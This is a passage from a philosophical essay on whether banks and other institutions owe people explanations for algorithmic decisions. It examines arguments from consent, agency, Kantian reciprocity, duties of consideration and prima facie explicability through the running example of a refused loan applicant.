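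They reject the asymmetry thesis and defend a symmetry thesis, which holds that a decision is problematic because of what it decides and how well it is justified, regardless of who or what makes it. Most people are happy to let an algorithm choose their songs or their route. But if an overworked doctor phones a patient and tells her without further explanation that she needs heart surgery, it is no comfort that the doctor is human. De Groot, in a thesis on explanation rules in law, likewise finds that the harms people ascribe to algorithms resemble much older ones, and that such rules already served less privileged people badly before automation. Kim and Routledge agree only in part. They hold that consent is unusually incomplete with algorithms, since a doctor can often describe a simple operation fully in advance. This is hard to reconcile with O'Neill's point, which they also use, that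 doctors can't give such a full description.

Jongepier and Keymolen base the right on deliberative agency, the ability to reach judgements and to make and carry out plans for one's own reasons. This ability depends on knowledge. Nobody can properly choose between the train and the plane to Amsterdam, for example, without knowing roughly how long each takes and what it costs. But people can lack knowledge without anyone having wronged them, so Jongepier and Keymolen add two conditions. Some other person or institution must have the missing knowledge or be responsible for providing it, and the knowledge must matter to the person's core deliberative agency, which concerns the beliefs and goals that are important to her identity or way of life. A driver who doesn't know that a roundabout is closed will be late, but his core agency is intact, whereas that of a patient who agrees to surgery without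 knowing her chances of recovery is impaired.

On this view, people need an explanation that gives reasons and not just causes. Someone who has lost a job will not usually accept an account of the manager's habits or brain activity as an answer. Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, similarly argue that understanding why a decision is correct serves trustworthiness, contestability and planning better than access to an algorithm's inner workings. If they are right, the bank should spend more effort on defending the cut-off and the use of the debt ratio, and less on disclosing how the model works.

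Jongepier and Keymolen support their view by comparing unexplained decisions with lies. When someone borrows money with no intention of repaying it, the lender agrees to a loan but is really making a gift, and never had the chance to decide whether to make one. Withholding an explanation, or giving one too technical to follow, can also prevent people from choosing what to do.

Liars interfere with other people's beliefs, while those who stay silent may only leave them alone, which weakens the comparison. The comparison depends on the condition about responsibility to make silence wrong. If the bank meets that condition just by having the information, then anyone who knows something important about my life owes me that information. If the bank must instead be responsible for providing it, we need to know why it is responsible, which was the original question. The scope of the right is also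 unclear. Jongepier and Keymolen say that we have a right to know why a friend is late, but this seems as trivial as the roundabout example.

### Acting and understanding

In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, Rubel, Castro and Pham make a more precise proposal about what information people must have if others are to respect their autonomy. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand one's situation and decide what to think and feel about it.

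Their main example of damaged practical agency is Catherine Taylor of Arkansas. The Red Cross turned her down for a job because a background-check company had confused her with a woman of the same name in Illinois who faced a drug charge. At least ten other companies had false reports about her. She had scarcely consented to any of this, but her claim under their principle doesn't depend on consent. A person has a claim to information about a decision system if the system has restricted what she can do, its effects weigh heavily on a significant part of her life, and the information would help her correct or mitigate those effects. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and purports to judge people by things they are responsible for, as a criminal-record check does. Because the system itself must have restricted her, the principle doesn't oblige every bystander who has the information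 to give it to her.

Carmen Arroyo's case is different. She wanted her son Mikhail to move into her apartment after an accident left him unable to walk, speak or care for himself. The manager turned him down because a screening product reported a disqualifying criminal record, without giving details. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. Arroyo learned the reason too late to do anything useful with it. Rubel and colleagues think she still had a claim to know it. They base this claim on cognitive agency, and they think high stakes are enough to support it. They draw on the philosopher Thomas Hill, who argued that even a kind lie that doesn't change what a person does is an affront to her autonomy, because it stops her from seeing her situation as it is.

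Claims based on cognitive agency arise more easily but require less information to satisfy. Arroyo needed only the morally important facts, for example that an automated system had made the check without taking her son's condition into account. All these claims are defeasible, and the more burdensome the information is to provide, the more easily other considerations outweigh them. Rubel and colleagues also trace the claims to a duty of autonomous beings to support one another's autonomy, so those who control information about important decisions often owe it to the people affected. Their defence of rights is therefore less straightforward than it first appears.

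*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (Vaassen, 2022) defends a narrower argument based on practical agency alone. In its example, a system called GOV-1 selects candidates for all government jobs. The system is fair, more accurate than any alternative and open to appeal, and the public trusts it. But a student who wants to work for the government cannot tell whether to aim for high grades, spend a year abroad or stay in the student union. GOV-1 therefore prevents her from shaping her life according to her goals, and would still do so if it were more accurate.

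Vaassen acknowledges that this argument shows only that transparency is valuable as a means, so it doesn't support explanations that people can't use, such as a list of which nodes in a network were active. Publishing the criteria may also do harm. If attending an expensive private university improves a candidate's chances, the rich will be best placed to benefit from knowing this. If belonging to a debate club does, students will join for the credit, and membership will become a worse sign of ability. Requiring reasons that laypeople can follow may also push experts, and perhaps algorithms, towards worse reasons. These are grounds for weighing autonomy against other values in each case, but Vaassen does not think they defeat the argument.

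### The loan applicant who can do nothing

On the consent argument, the bank should have told the loan applicant beforehand that a model would score her. After the refusal, she has a remedial claim only if the bank harmed or wronged her, and turning down a risky loan does not obviously do either. If a clerk typed 0.42 instead of 0.24, the bank did wrong her, but she would need the updating right to find out. So the argument gives her an explanation, but the reason is slightly odd because, if the bank stays silent, her complaint is that it used her data without proper consent. Most people would complain about how the bank treated them when it turned them down.

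The agency arguments capture that complaint better. Vaassen would want the bank to tell her that she would have got the loan with lower debt payments, and Jongepier and Keymolen would also want it to give its reasons for the cut-off. Cheon reports an objection from the philosopher Scott Robbins, who thinks explanations should go to the operator. He argues that an applicant who is told her debt ratio was too high cannot judge whether that was a good reason to refuse her. Cheon replies that the applicant may also need background knowledge, but that she still needs the explanation to make that judgement.

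Suppose that the applicant who faces a final refusal and is too old to borrow elsewhere has closed her account, and that the bank made no mistake. She has no plans that an explanation could improve, so Vaassen's argument gives her no right to one. She also no longer has to decide whether to trust the bank. Kim and Routledge could answer that a promise binds even when the other person no longer gains from it, but the bank implicitly promised her a way to judge whether to trust it, and she no longer needs one. If the clerk had made the typing error, she would still be owed an apology and the explanation that goes with it.

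That leaves cognitive agency. Rubel and colleagues say explicitly that a person keeps her claim to understand her situation even when it is hopeless. Suppose the bank, to spare her feelings, told her it had stopped lending to anyone that month. Nothing in her life would go differently, but she would have good reason to resent the lie. The case is less clear if the bank gives no reason at all, because silence is generally harder to condemn than lying. But the bank judged her, and she may spend years believing that it thought her dishonest when the trouble was her debts and a short credit history. Two truthful sentences would correct that. They would have to reach her personally, because an adviser can use an explanation to contest a decision or plan a new application on her behalf, but he can't understand it for her.

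## A duty that rests on reciprocity between persons

The case for a right starts from the applicant and what an explanation would do for her. Brand and Nannini start from the employee who confirms her refusal. In *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, which they wrote for a 2023 workshop on AI and moral philosophy, they argue that he cannot treat her as morality requires unless he understands why the system scored her as it did. They regard explainability as a duty before it is a right, and they quote the French philosopher Simone Weil's claim that obligations come before rights. Their argument is compressed, but it seems to run as follows:

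1. A moral duty binds two people only if both stand under the same authority, so that each would accept the duty if they exchanged roles.
2. Two parties can stand under the same authority only if they share reasons and are the same kind of being.
3. An AI system is not the same kind of being as a human, so it cannot owe the applicant anything. Only the people who use it can.
4. An operator who endorses an output without knowing the reasons for it acts as the system's instrument, not as an agent with reasons to share.
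5. An explanation lets the operator judge those reasons and adopt or reject them, which restores his agency and, with it, his moral relation to the applicant.
6. Therefore, people who use opaque systems to decide about others have a duty to develop and use explanations.

Brand and Nannini present this as a correction to a moral literature that mostly treats explainability as a universal right. They cite Guidotti and colleagues (2019) and Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020), but both works are surveys of technical methods in computing journals, so they are weak evidence of what moral philosophers think. Such a survey may mention the right to explanation that some lawyers find in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, without defending a moral right. The philosophers who do defend a moral right don't make it universal. Vredenburgh limits hers to high-stakes decisions by institutions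 that people cannot avoid, and Kim and Routledge tie theirs to consent.

### Standing under the same law

The idea that duties are reciprocal comes from Christine Korsgaard, a Harvard philosopher who defends a revised version of Immanuel Kant's ethics. Brand and Nannini take an example from her 2018 book on animals. A woman can oblige her neighbour to do something by appealing to French law, but only if he is French. (French law also binds foreigners in France, but this doesn't affect the point.) By appealing to the law, she accepts that it binds her too. If she tells him that the law forbids bonfires and then lights one herself, he can reasonably conclude that she was just giving him an order.

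In their example, a small business owner asks a bank for a loan and demands that it judge her application on merit. If the bank has a duty to do this, she must accept that the bank employee could demand the same of her if they changed places. If she wants impartial treatment as an applicant but would favour her friends as a banker, she is only expressing a preference.

Korsgaard's 2004 lecture *Fellow Creatures* explains why Kant thought a duty needs this mutual acceptance. Kant imagined the rational beings who respect one another as members of a "Kingdom of Ends", a kind of constitutional democracy in which every citizen has a voice in making the laws. On this view, moral laws are the ones that all rational beings make together. Brand and Nannini contrast this with David Hume's view, which they say treats moral duties as social contracts based on power. If Hume were right, a bank that needed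 nothing from an applicant might owe her very little.

The argument depends heavily on whether people make moral laws or discover them. Korsgaard reads Kant as saying that we create reasons and values through moral lawmaking. Someone who thinks the reasons for and against a loan are just facts could reply that a machine might track them accurately without being party to any law, as a thermometer tracks temperature. For Korsgaard, accuracy would not be enough, because the applicant addresses the claim to somebody who is subject to the same law and can recognise it.

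But exchanging roles is a weak test of which duties people have. A rule that banks explain every refusal passes it, and so does a rule that they explain none, provided that bankers accept getting no explanation when they apply for loans themselves. Kant's ethics may contain ways to choose between these rules, but Brand and Nannini don't use them. They treat reciprocity as a necessary condition of any duty and take the duties themselves as already established. In their bank example, the employee already has a duty to the applicant to judge the application on merit. The duty to explain derives from this one, because the employee cannot properly fulfil it without explanations.

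### Why the model cannot take the employee's place

Brand and Nannini think that two parties can exchange roles only if they share a basic constitution, in this case being human. An AI system does not justify its actions by moral norms as people do. It also isn't vulnerable, so it lacks the fear of death and the insecurities that shape how humans reason about their conduct. Brand and Nannini allow that it is a moral agent in a thin sense, because it does a job in which a human would have moral duties, but it cannot exchange roles with a loan applicant.

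Korsgaard's distinction between rationality and intelligence supports part of this. Intelligence, in her account, is the ability to learn from experience. A puppy that has met a porcupine shows intelligence when it avoids the next one. A rational being can also notice that she is inclined to act on certain grounds and ask whether she should. A credit-scoring model has at most the puppy's kind of intelligence. It has learned from past loans that people with heavy debts default more often, but it never considers whether to count debts against anyone.

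However, Korsgaard does not make being human the condition. She thinks other rational beings may exist, and that which beings are rational is partly an empirical question. If an AI system could assess its own grounds for acting, it would meet her condition for rationality without being human. Brand and Nannini would presumably reply that it still wasn't vulnerable. Brand has since given vulnerability a larger role in *Put Yourself in My Shoes* (2025), which is summarised on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers. The paper is about algorithm aversion, the tendency to prefer human decisions even when people know that an algorithm performs better. Researchers usually treat this as a bias that makes decisions slower and less accurate. Brand thinks they overlook that supporters and sceptics of algorithmic decisions are speaking different moral languages.

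The requirement that both parties be the same kind of being faces another difficulty. Korsgaard (2011) explains in *Interacting with Animals* that Kant denied people have obligations to animals because he thought obligation was grounded in a reciprocal relation among rational beings. She argues that his theory nevertheless supports such obligations. Sebo (2019), reviewing her book, reports her argument that if rational agents agree among themselves to extend rights to non-rational beings, they owe duties to those beings, even though those beings took no part in the agreement. So people can have a reciprocity-based duty to a creature that could never change places with them.

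Brand and Nannini anticipate this objection in a footnote. They concede that reciprocal lawmaking does not work for children and animals, but point out that AI is different because it always replaces a fully rational person, such as a bank employee. This is a good reply, though it shows that they need less than they claim. People can have duties to a being that cannot assess reasons, but such a being has no duties itself, and the AI takes the place of the party who has the duty. Brand and Nannini can therefore drop the requirement of a shared constitution and require only that whoever decides be able to recognise the applicant's claim and respond to it.

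### The employee who cannot say why

According to Brand and Nannini, a good loan officer bases his decisions on reasons. If an applicant earns plenty relative to her debts, he counts this in her favour because his principle is to lend to people who can repay. An employee who confirms whatever an opaque model recommends can offer no such reason. If he refused an applicant and she asked why, he could say only that the AI recommended it. Brand and Nannini conclude that his decision is effectively arbitrary and that he is acting as a tool of the system.

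Calling the employee a tool seems too strong, even on Korsgaard's account of action. In her example, the smell of a baking pie can make someone salivate or go to the kitchen. Only going to the kitchen is an action, because the person takes her interest in the pie as a reason to go. The employee likewise takes the low score as a reason to refuse, and he can ask himself whether it is a good one. Suppose the bank has shown him that 712 of 1,000 past borrowers who scored close to 0.71 repaid, and that it loses money on any group in which fewer than 750 do. He still doesn't know how the model reached this applicant's score, but he knows why a low score counts against lending, and he would stop relying on the model if its record got worse. People rely on thermometers and pregnancy tests in the same way, and doing so doesn't make them tools of those devices.

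In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends a similar position about science. Responding to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, Peters argues that developers can be epistemically responsible for how their opaque systems process information. People may be uncertain about what caused an output, but scientists who use no AI also face uncertainty, because any inference from observed cases to new ones can be wrong.

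Brand and Nannini could make two replies on behalf of the applicant. First, the bank may not have the track record the employee is relying on. *When is explainable AI useful?* (2025) distinguishes outputs that someone can verify independently from outputs that nobody can, and loan decisions fall between the two. The bank finds out whether an applicant would repay only if it lends to her, so it cannot tell which of its refusals were mistaken. The 1,000 borrowers who scored near 0.71 must therefore date from before the bank adopted its cut-off of 0.75 (or come from another lender), and every year they become a worse guide to present applicants.

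More importantly, a track record is the wrong kind of reason, because it describes a group, while the bank's duty is to judge this woman's application on its merits. She might say that the debt figure looks wrong, or that her credit history is short because she used to live abroad. An employee who knows only how often the model is right cannot tell whether either point affects her score, so although he is still an agent, he can't discuss her case with her.

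This makes the argument less about the employee's agency than about whether anyone can answer for the decision. In *Clarifying the moral foundation of explainable AI*, a short earlier statement of his view, Brand already leans this way. He argues that explanations allow people to justify what they do in morally important situations, which enables them to take responsibility and so keep meaningful control over AI. In *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel, Schmidt and colleagues (2022) argue for a similar conclusion from the premise that people are responsible only for what they know enough about. If a bank puts an employee in the process so that someone is responsible for its refusals, he needs an explanation of the output before he can take that responsibility. Without one, the bank could blame him for a refusal he had no way of knowing was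 wrong.

### What feature weights give the employee

Brand and Nannini take their comparison between feature weights and motivating reasons from Baum and colleagues. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that the comparison fails on both main accounts of how an agent's reasons explain an action. On the first account, the explanation identifies mental states or dispositions that move the agent. But treating something as a reason involves seeing it as counting in favour of an action, and it is unclear how an opaque model's internal states could amount to that. On the second account, the explanation interprets the agent so that her action makes sense from her own point of view, which requires her to have recognisable beliefs and concerns.

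If the applicant asks a human loan officer why he counts debts against her, he can say that people with heavy debts often fall behind on payments and that he doesn't want to make her situation worse. A post-hoc method can attribute −0.06 to the debt ratio, but neither the method nor the model provides a reason why debts ought to count. Graff concludes that the outputs of post-hoc methods are better understood as causal explanations, and warns that calling them reasons may lead users to expect too much of them and rely on them too heavily.

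Brand and Nannini can accept this and keep their conclusion, since the employee can still adopt the data as his own grounds for refusing. But to do that he has to know why a high debt ratio matters and when it doesn't, which is more than the phrase "motivating reasons" suggests.

*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* argues that human decisions are less opaque than AI decisions partly because people who state their reasons tend to regulate their later conduct to fit them. If the employee tells the applicant that he refused her because of her debt ratio, he will feel some pressure to refuse the next person with the same ratio, or at least to find a relevant difference. Listing the model's weights does not influence its later decisions in this way.

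The employee's new reasons are worth little if the explanation is false. Suppose the model marked the applicant down for her postcode, but the post-hoc method attributes the low score to her debts. The employee considers heavy debts a good ground for refusal, so he adopts this reason and sincerely gives it to her. He now has a reason of his own, but her postcode still determined the outcome, and he is less likely to notice this than if he had received no explanation. Brand and Nannini acknowledge that their case depends on truthful explanations and that in some studies explanations did not improve users' understanding.

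Even a true explanation restores the employee's agency only if he has the authority to act on it. Suppose the explanation correctly attributes −0.04 to the applicant's short credit history, and he knows that she has always paid her debts abroad. Without that deduction she would score 0.75, just enough for the loan. If the bank lets him approve her, the explanation has restored his agency, as Brand and Nannini hope. If he has to confirm the refusal anyway, he understands the decision but is still an instrument, though now of the bank. He also needs time to use the explanation, and an employee who must get through 240 files in an eight-hour day has only two minutes for each.

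### An explanation the applicant may never see

In this argument, the duty is owed to the applicant, but the explanation goes to the employee. Brand and Nannini often speak of explanations as helping the humans whom AI systems affect, yet the bank could do everything their reasoning about agency requires without telling the applicant why it refused her. The employee could read the explanation, check the figures, decide that her debts are a good reason to refuse her and send a one-line rejection. He would have exercised his agency, but she would know no more than if he had confirmed the score without looking.

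Brand and Nannini would probably say that this employee has not shared his reasons, and that the parties to a duty must be "reason-sharing agents". But sharing reasons can mean holding them in common or communicating them. In their account of shared authority, the two parties share the reasons that place them under the same moral law. The applicant and the employee share these if both accept that banks should judge applications on merit, even if he never tells her why he thought hers had too little. To derive a duty to explain the refusal to her from this shared moral law, Brand and Nannini need another premise, for example that a person who judges someone must also be willing to defend the judgement to her.

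Without such a premise, their view starts to look like one that Korsgaard criticises. Kant thought that people should treat animals kindly mainly because cruelty would damage their own moral character. Korsgaard objects, as Sebo reports, that if we treat animals well for our sake and not for theirs, we are treating them as means, which does nothing for our moral character. An explanation that protects the employee's agency might likewise seem to be for his sake and not the applicant's. Brand and Nannini can answer that they value his agency because she has a claim on somebody who can recognise that claim, which a mere instrument can't do. This makes the duty a duty to her. If the employee confirms the refusal without thinking, he wrongs her even if the refusal was correct, because nobody considered her application.

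That is an advantage in the case of the applicant who is too old to borrow elsewhere and has no use for an explanation. She can still complain that no one at the bank gave her a hearing. But if she wants to know why the bank turned her down, the argument so far doesn't establish that the bank must tell her.

Cheon avoids this gap by giving the duty two purposes. On this view, decision-makers have a prima facie duty to make their algorithms explicable, both to support their own autonomy and to make the trust of the people they decide about warranted. The reason for giving the applicant an explanation then doesn't have to follow from the reason for giving the employee one. The two explanations may also need different content. The employee could use a ranking of the features and a warning about the cases in which the model tends to fail, while the applicant might want the debt ratio the bank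 recorded for her and the reason for the cut-off.

Korsgaard's work also suggests a more direct argument for a duty to the applicant. On Korsgaard's reading of Kant, to treat someone as a mere means is to use her for one's own ends in a way she could not possibly consent to. People cannot consent to being deceived, because deception works only if they don't know what is happening. Korsgaard also reads Kant as holding that people should, as far as possible, cooperate voluntarily for ends that everyone concerned can share. An applicant can hardly share the bank's ends if she doesn't know what it is trying to achieve by rejecting people like her. This would support telling her the purpose of the rule, perhaps before she applies. It would less clearly support explaining her own refusal, since a bank that says openly that it won't explain its decisions has not deceived her about that, and she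 can decide whether to apply on those terms, though her consent means much less if every lender adopts them.

### When no employee confirms the refusal

Suppose the bank now lets the software send out refusals by itself, so there is no operator whose agency an explanation could restore. If Brand and Nannini's argument did not apply here, a bank could escape the duty to explain by removing the last human from the process, which would be absurd.

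Brand's work on autonomous weapons points to a stricter answer. In *Why reciprocity prohibits autonomous weapons systems in war* (2023), he argues for a categorical ban on them. On his view, the rules of war are duties that hold regardless of outcomes, and a weapon that selects its own targets cannot properly acknowledge the people it attacks. The same reasoning would seem to forbid a bank to refuse loans without human involvement, since software can't acknowledge an applicant either. More generally, it would forbid fully automated decisions wherever the decision-maker owes something to the person concerned. This would include automatic approvals, even though they might be harmless because nobody would object to them.

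Télécom Paris' *PhD defense Joshua Brand* (2026) describes a doctoral thesis that takes this broader view. Brand argues that explainability sustains relationships of duty and right on which every other consideration depends, including efficiency and accuracy. He accepts that this makes the requirement to explain "far broader and stricter" than usual, and considers its clarity an advantage for policy. The requirement is stricter because, if duties and rights cannot exist without explanations, there is nothing to weigh explanations against. Vredenburgh, by contrast, can ask whether an explanation is too burdensome for what it protects.

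Sass (2025) challenges the case for human decision-makers by looking at outcomes. According to PhilPeople's summary of the exchange, Sass argues that algorithms may do better than people even at fairness and compassion, and that an institution could honour Brand's humanistic concern in how it communicates with people, without giving humans discretion over the decision. The bank could let the software decide and have a kind, well-informed employee explain the result. This might be better for the applicant than the arrangement Brand and Nannini defend, because she would actually get an explanation.

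Brand calls his reply, also from 2025, a transcendental argument for shared humanity. In such an argument, one starts from something we accept and infers what must already be in place for it to be possible. Here, the argument would be that fairness is something people owe one another, so a process with no person on the other side cannot be fair in this sense, even if it distributes loans evenly.

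A Kantian might also object to Sass's appeal to better outcomes. Korsgaard denies that one person's gain can make up for another's loss, because there is no third party for whom the total is better. Suppose human reviewers wrongly refuse 40 of every 1,000 reliable applicants, and an algorithm wrongly refuses 25, including 10 whom the humans would have approved. Switching to the algorithm then spares 25 people and harms 10, and on Korsgaard's view the gains to the 25 do not make up for the losses to the 10. This objection is weaker than it looks, because none of the 1,000 knows before applying which group she will be in, and each has a 2.5% chance of wrongful refusal under the algorithm instead of 4%. Each could therefore choose the algorithm for her own sake, without counting anyone else's gains. She might even accept it as either banker or applicant, which is the test Brand and Nannini set.

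A human can stay in the relation without a ban because, as Jongepier and Keymolen point out, people are always involved somewhere. The managers who chose the model and set the cut-off are rational, could one day need a loan themselves, and can ask whether the model's grounds for refusing people are good. If they adopted it without finding out, they would be instruments of the system. So the argument can still establish a duty to explain when no employee sees the individual file, but the explanation would cover how the model treats applicants in general. The managers could defend the rule to the applicant without knowing anything about her case. If a clerk had typed 0.42 for 0.24, somebody would have to look at her file to correct the mistake, and reciprocity alone does not settle who should do that.

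## Duties that come with the role of decision-maker

Checking the applicant's file could simply be part of the job of judging her. On this view, anyone who takes on decisions about other people must make them properly, whether or not they could ever change places with those people. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) defend an account of this kind in *What We Owe to Decision-Subjects*. They observe that many scholars object to opaque systems in high-stakes decisions such as loans and parole, but that no account of why transparent systems are morally better has won wide acceptance. They argue that decision-makers owe decision subjects duties of consideration, which the use of automated systems sometimes violates.

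### What it takes to consider someone

Duties of consideration are partly epistemic and partly practical. The epistemic part concerns what the bank believes about the loan applicant. The bank should consider the evidence about whether she will repay and weigh it properly. The practical part concerns how the bank acts on this belief. If it refuses her the loan, its reasons should be good reasons for treating her that way.

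An opaque model can lead the bank to breach the epistemic duty even if its scores are accurate on average. Suppose the applicant spent six months out of work caring for her father and then went back to her old job. Of the 1,000 past borrowers who scored near 0.71, 712 repaid. But 50 of them had a similar gap for the same reason, and 45 of those repaid. On that evidence her chance of repaying is nearer 90% than 71%, well above the bank's cut-off. Because the model is opaque, the bank can't tell that it treats every gap as ordinary unemployment, so employees don't know to look in her file for the reason.

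The duty can't be to consider everything, because every lender stops gathering evidence at some point. An employee reading the file might have given the gap too much weight or missed it, and a model might weigh the evidence better than any employee could. Grant and colleagues say only that automated systems sometimes violate these duties, which is compatible with a system helping a bank to meet them.

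Even a perfect prediction would not settle what a decision-maker should do. Suppose a parole board uses a risk score that is higher for prisoners whose parents went to prison. This fact may predict reoffending, yet the board may think it unfair to keep a man locked up for longer because of what his father did. The board could discount that factor if the system were transparent, but with an opaque system it can't tell how much of the score comes from the father's record, so a factor that every member rejects may decide the case.

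Grant and colleagues conclude that such violations count heavily against using opaque systems but don't rule it out. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) likewise sets a default against deploying them, but drops it if a system clearly improves outcomes, streamlines a process or reduces the resources needed. Almost any credit model would pass that test, since it saves staff time. If the bank owes the applicant proper consideration, saving a few euros on her file seems the wrong sort of reason to withhold it.

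### People are opaque too

Grant and colleagues hold that their approach can answer three major challenges to the moral importance of transparency. Its ability to answer objections is clearest with two that recur throughout the wider debate.

Human decision-makers are opaque too. A loan officer cannot observe the brain processes that led him to refuse someone, and the reasons he gives may not be the ones that moved him. Zerilli and colleagues (2018) think explanations of algorithms should resemble the ones we give of people when we cite their beliefs and aims, rather than describe a system's internal architecture. A defender of duties of consideration can agree, because considering an application doesn't require knowing how one's own brain works. An officer who refuses people on a hunch breaches the duty, just as a bank with an opaque model may. But the defender then has to accept that a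 bank could meet the duty with a model whose inner workings nobody understands, provided somebody can find out which considerations counted and judge whether they should have.

The other objection is that accuracy matters more than understanding. Cheon reports that the philosopher Alex John London thinks it is a mistake in medicine to put explicability before reliability. The reply is that good results don't fulfil a duty to consider someone. A judge who convicts a guilty man without reading the file has reached the correct verdict but still wronged him. This example shows that accuracy isn't all that matters, but not how much accuracy a bank should give up for the sake of understanding. Applicants wrongly denied a loan because the bank used a less accurate method would also have a complaint.

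### Considering without explaining

A decision-maker can consider someone properly without explaining the decision. For example, an employee might check an applicant's file carefully and then send her a one-line rejection.

A bank can also explain a decision that nobody considered. Its model might make the decision and a second program might write an accurate, courteous letter about the applicant's debts, which the bank sends unread. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) discusses this possibility in public administration. Predictive AI can recommend the result officials reached in the most similar past cases, and generative AI can supply the reasons, so an overworked official need only sign. The law professor Adam Samaha has offered justifications for some kinds of rubber-stamping, for instance that it can produce decisions of acceptable quality at a tolerable cost. AUSPUBLAW's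 article discusses whether thinking is a duty that officials cannot delegate. If it is, the official who only signs has failed in that duty, even though the citizen may receive a better statement of reasons than a conscientious official would have had time to write.

So duties of consideration establish only indirectly that the applicant should get an explanation. First, an organisation that must disclose how its systems decide has an incentive to understand and validate them, as *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues. A bank that expects questions about its refusals is more likely to find out how its model handles gaps in employment. Second, an explanation gives the applicant evidence of how the bank treated her. If the letter mentions a gap but not her father, she knows that nobody read that part of the form.

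On this account, however, the explanation is a safeguard, and another safeguard might replace it. An inspector who sampled the bank's files could also discover that nobody was reading them. The applicant who is too old to borrow elsewhere has a right to complain if the bank never considered her. Whether the bank must also tell her why it refused her depends on how else anyone could check that it had considered her.

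### Explicability as a duty in its own right

Cheon argues for a duty to explain that does not rest on consideration. Cheon starts from a list of principles for AI ethics by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, who took four from medical ethics (beneficence, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice) and added explicability. They did not make clear how binding explicability was. Since ethicists usually treat the other four as prima facie duties, Cheon proposes treating explicability the same way. The duty is to make machine-learning algorithms explicable when people use them in morally significant situations, above all to assess someone's abilities or character in a way that affects her life. It does not cover a program that plays the board game Go.

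Several things can override this duty. An opaque system may diagnose a disease more accurately than any explicable one, and a wrong diagnosis can do serious harm. In an emergency there may be no time for explanations. A full explanation of a hiring decision might reveal sensitive information about an applicant. Explicability can also conflict with fairness, because a simple model may rely on a few variables that stand in for race or gender.

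Cheon adds that any such trade-off is legitimate only if the people affected accept or consent to it. Taken literally, this condition would change the nature of the duty, because greater accuracy alone could no longer override it. Someone who breaks a trivial promise to a friend so that he can help accident victims doesn't need the friend's permission. But if the bank needs the applicant's consent to withhold an explanation, only she can release it from the duty. The condition is more plausible for a group, as when a hospital consults patients before it adopts an opaque diagnostic tool.

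### Deriving the duty from older ones

In *An ethical intuitionist account of transparency of algorithms and its gradations*, Hayes (2020) derives a prima facie duty of explicability from the theory of W. D. Ross, who held that people can know some basic duties without inferring them from anything more fundamental. Ross's list includes keeping promises, making amends, justice and beneficence. Robert Audi later extended the list to ten and connected the duties to Kant's principle that we should treat persons as ends and never merely as means. He also described how more specific duties follow from the basic ones, much as a professional code applies general morality to a particular job.

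For Hayes, transparency is one of these specific duties, the duty to make something knowable. It draws on several of the basic ones:

- Sharing knowledge is an act of beneficence, and people need knowledge to improve themselves.
- Truthfulness requires that the information be correct.
- Depriving people of knowledge would be unjust.
- People who take on certain kinds of power implicitly promise to be open about how they use it.

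Of these premises, only justice and the implicit promise seem able to give the applicant a claim of her own. Truthfulness forbids the bank to lie to her, but staying silent isn't lying. Beneficence gives the bank some reason to inform anyone who would benefit, including a student writing a thesis on credit scoring, and on the usual view such a duty is owed to no one in particular. The appeal to justice is very brief. Withholding information from people is unjust only if they were entitled to it, so we need to know what entitled the applicant.

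Hayes partly answers this by making the strength of the duty depend on the relationship. The claim is especially strong when a coercive authority such as the police makes the decision, or when someone needs the information to prevent harm or obtain redress. This accounts for the case of the mistyped debt ratio, because the applicant can't correct a figure she has never seen. Hayes also regards knowledge as good in itself, which would give the bank at least some reason to explain a refusal to a woman who can do nothing about it. That reason alone is weak, though, since it would apply equally to her curious neighbour if she had no privacy to protect.

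### What remains when something overrides it

Hayes calls the duty "overridable but ineradicable", a phrase from Audi. Other duties can defeat it in a particular case without making it disappear. The Chicago police, for example, used an algorithm that scored people from 1 to 500 on their risk of involvement in gun violence, as victim or perpetrator. Publishing the list would have made it hard for those on it to find work, so the police had good reason to keep the names secret, but not to hide how the scores worked.

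To settle harder conflicts, Hayes uses Audi's principle that if the opposing duties are evenly balanced, we should prefer the option that avoids treating someone merely as a means. If a citizen asks the police what makes their number-plate cameras fail, the police may refuse to say, because the answer would help criminals to escape and the citizen loses little without it. A defendant who asks which inputs went into his risk score has a much stronger claim, because he may need the answer to challenge the score, and he may get an unfair prison sentence if he can't.

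When secrecy is justified, the people responsible still have duties. The public should probably always know that an algorithm exists and what part it plays. Developers and deployers who can't inform the public fully must open the system to an expert agency, and Hayes thinks little could override this duty. The agency would need enough power to hold them to account, and would report to the public without disclosing what has to stay secret. If explaining individual scores would help fraudsters forge loan applications, for example, the bank could still tell an applicant that a model had scored her, let the agency inspect the model, and have somebody check her debt ratio against her documents.

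Hayes does set one nearly absolute limit. Nobody should build or use a system for a purpose if it poses a significant risk of harm and no reasonable effort can make it explicable. Courts should therefore not use risk scores unless someone can give defendants reasons they can answer. In medicine, this limit conflicts with Cheon's view. Suppose an opaque system detects 95 of every 100 skin cancers and the best explicable one detects 88. Refusing to use the opaque system would leave seven more patients undiagnosed, which is also a harm. A ban is easier to justify in criminal cases, where the system may serve an aim the defendant doesn't share, than in medicine, where the patient usually wants what the system is meant to provide.

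### Whether explanations are for the operator

A bank that accepts the duty needs to know whom its explanations are for. Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, says they are for the operator, because the point of explicability is to preserve meaningful human control. Robbins uses "meaningful human control", a term from debates about autonomous weapons, for a person's ability to accept, disregard, challenge or overrule an algorithm's output. If a system detects a brain tumour and highlights the parts of the scan that led to the diagnosis, the highlighting probably means nothing to the patient, but the doctor, who is responsible for the diagnosis, can judge whether those parts support it.

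On this view, the operator needs to know the considerations behind the particular output, even if the system has a good track record. Robbins imagines that the world's best heart surgeon leaves a sponge inside a patient. A nurse who asks why would not be satisfied to hear that leaving it there must have been right because the best surgeon did it. Similarly, if a police officer tells a judge that a prisoner is high-risk, the judge will want to know whether the officer is relying on threats the prisoner made in custody or on the prisoner's skin colour.

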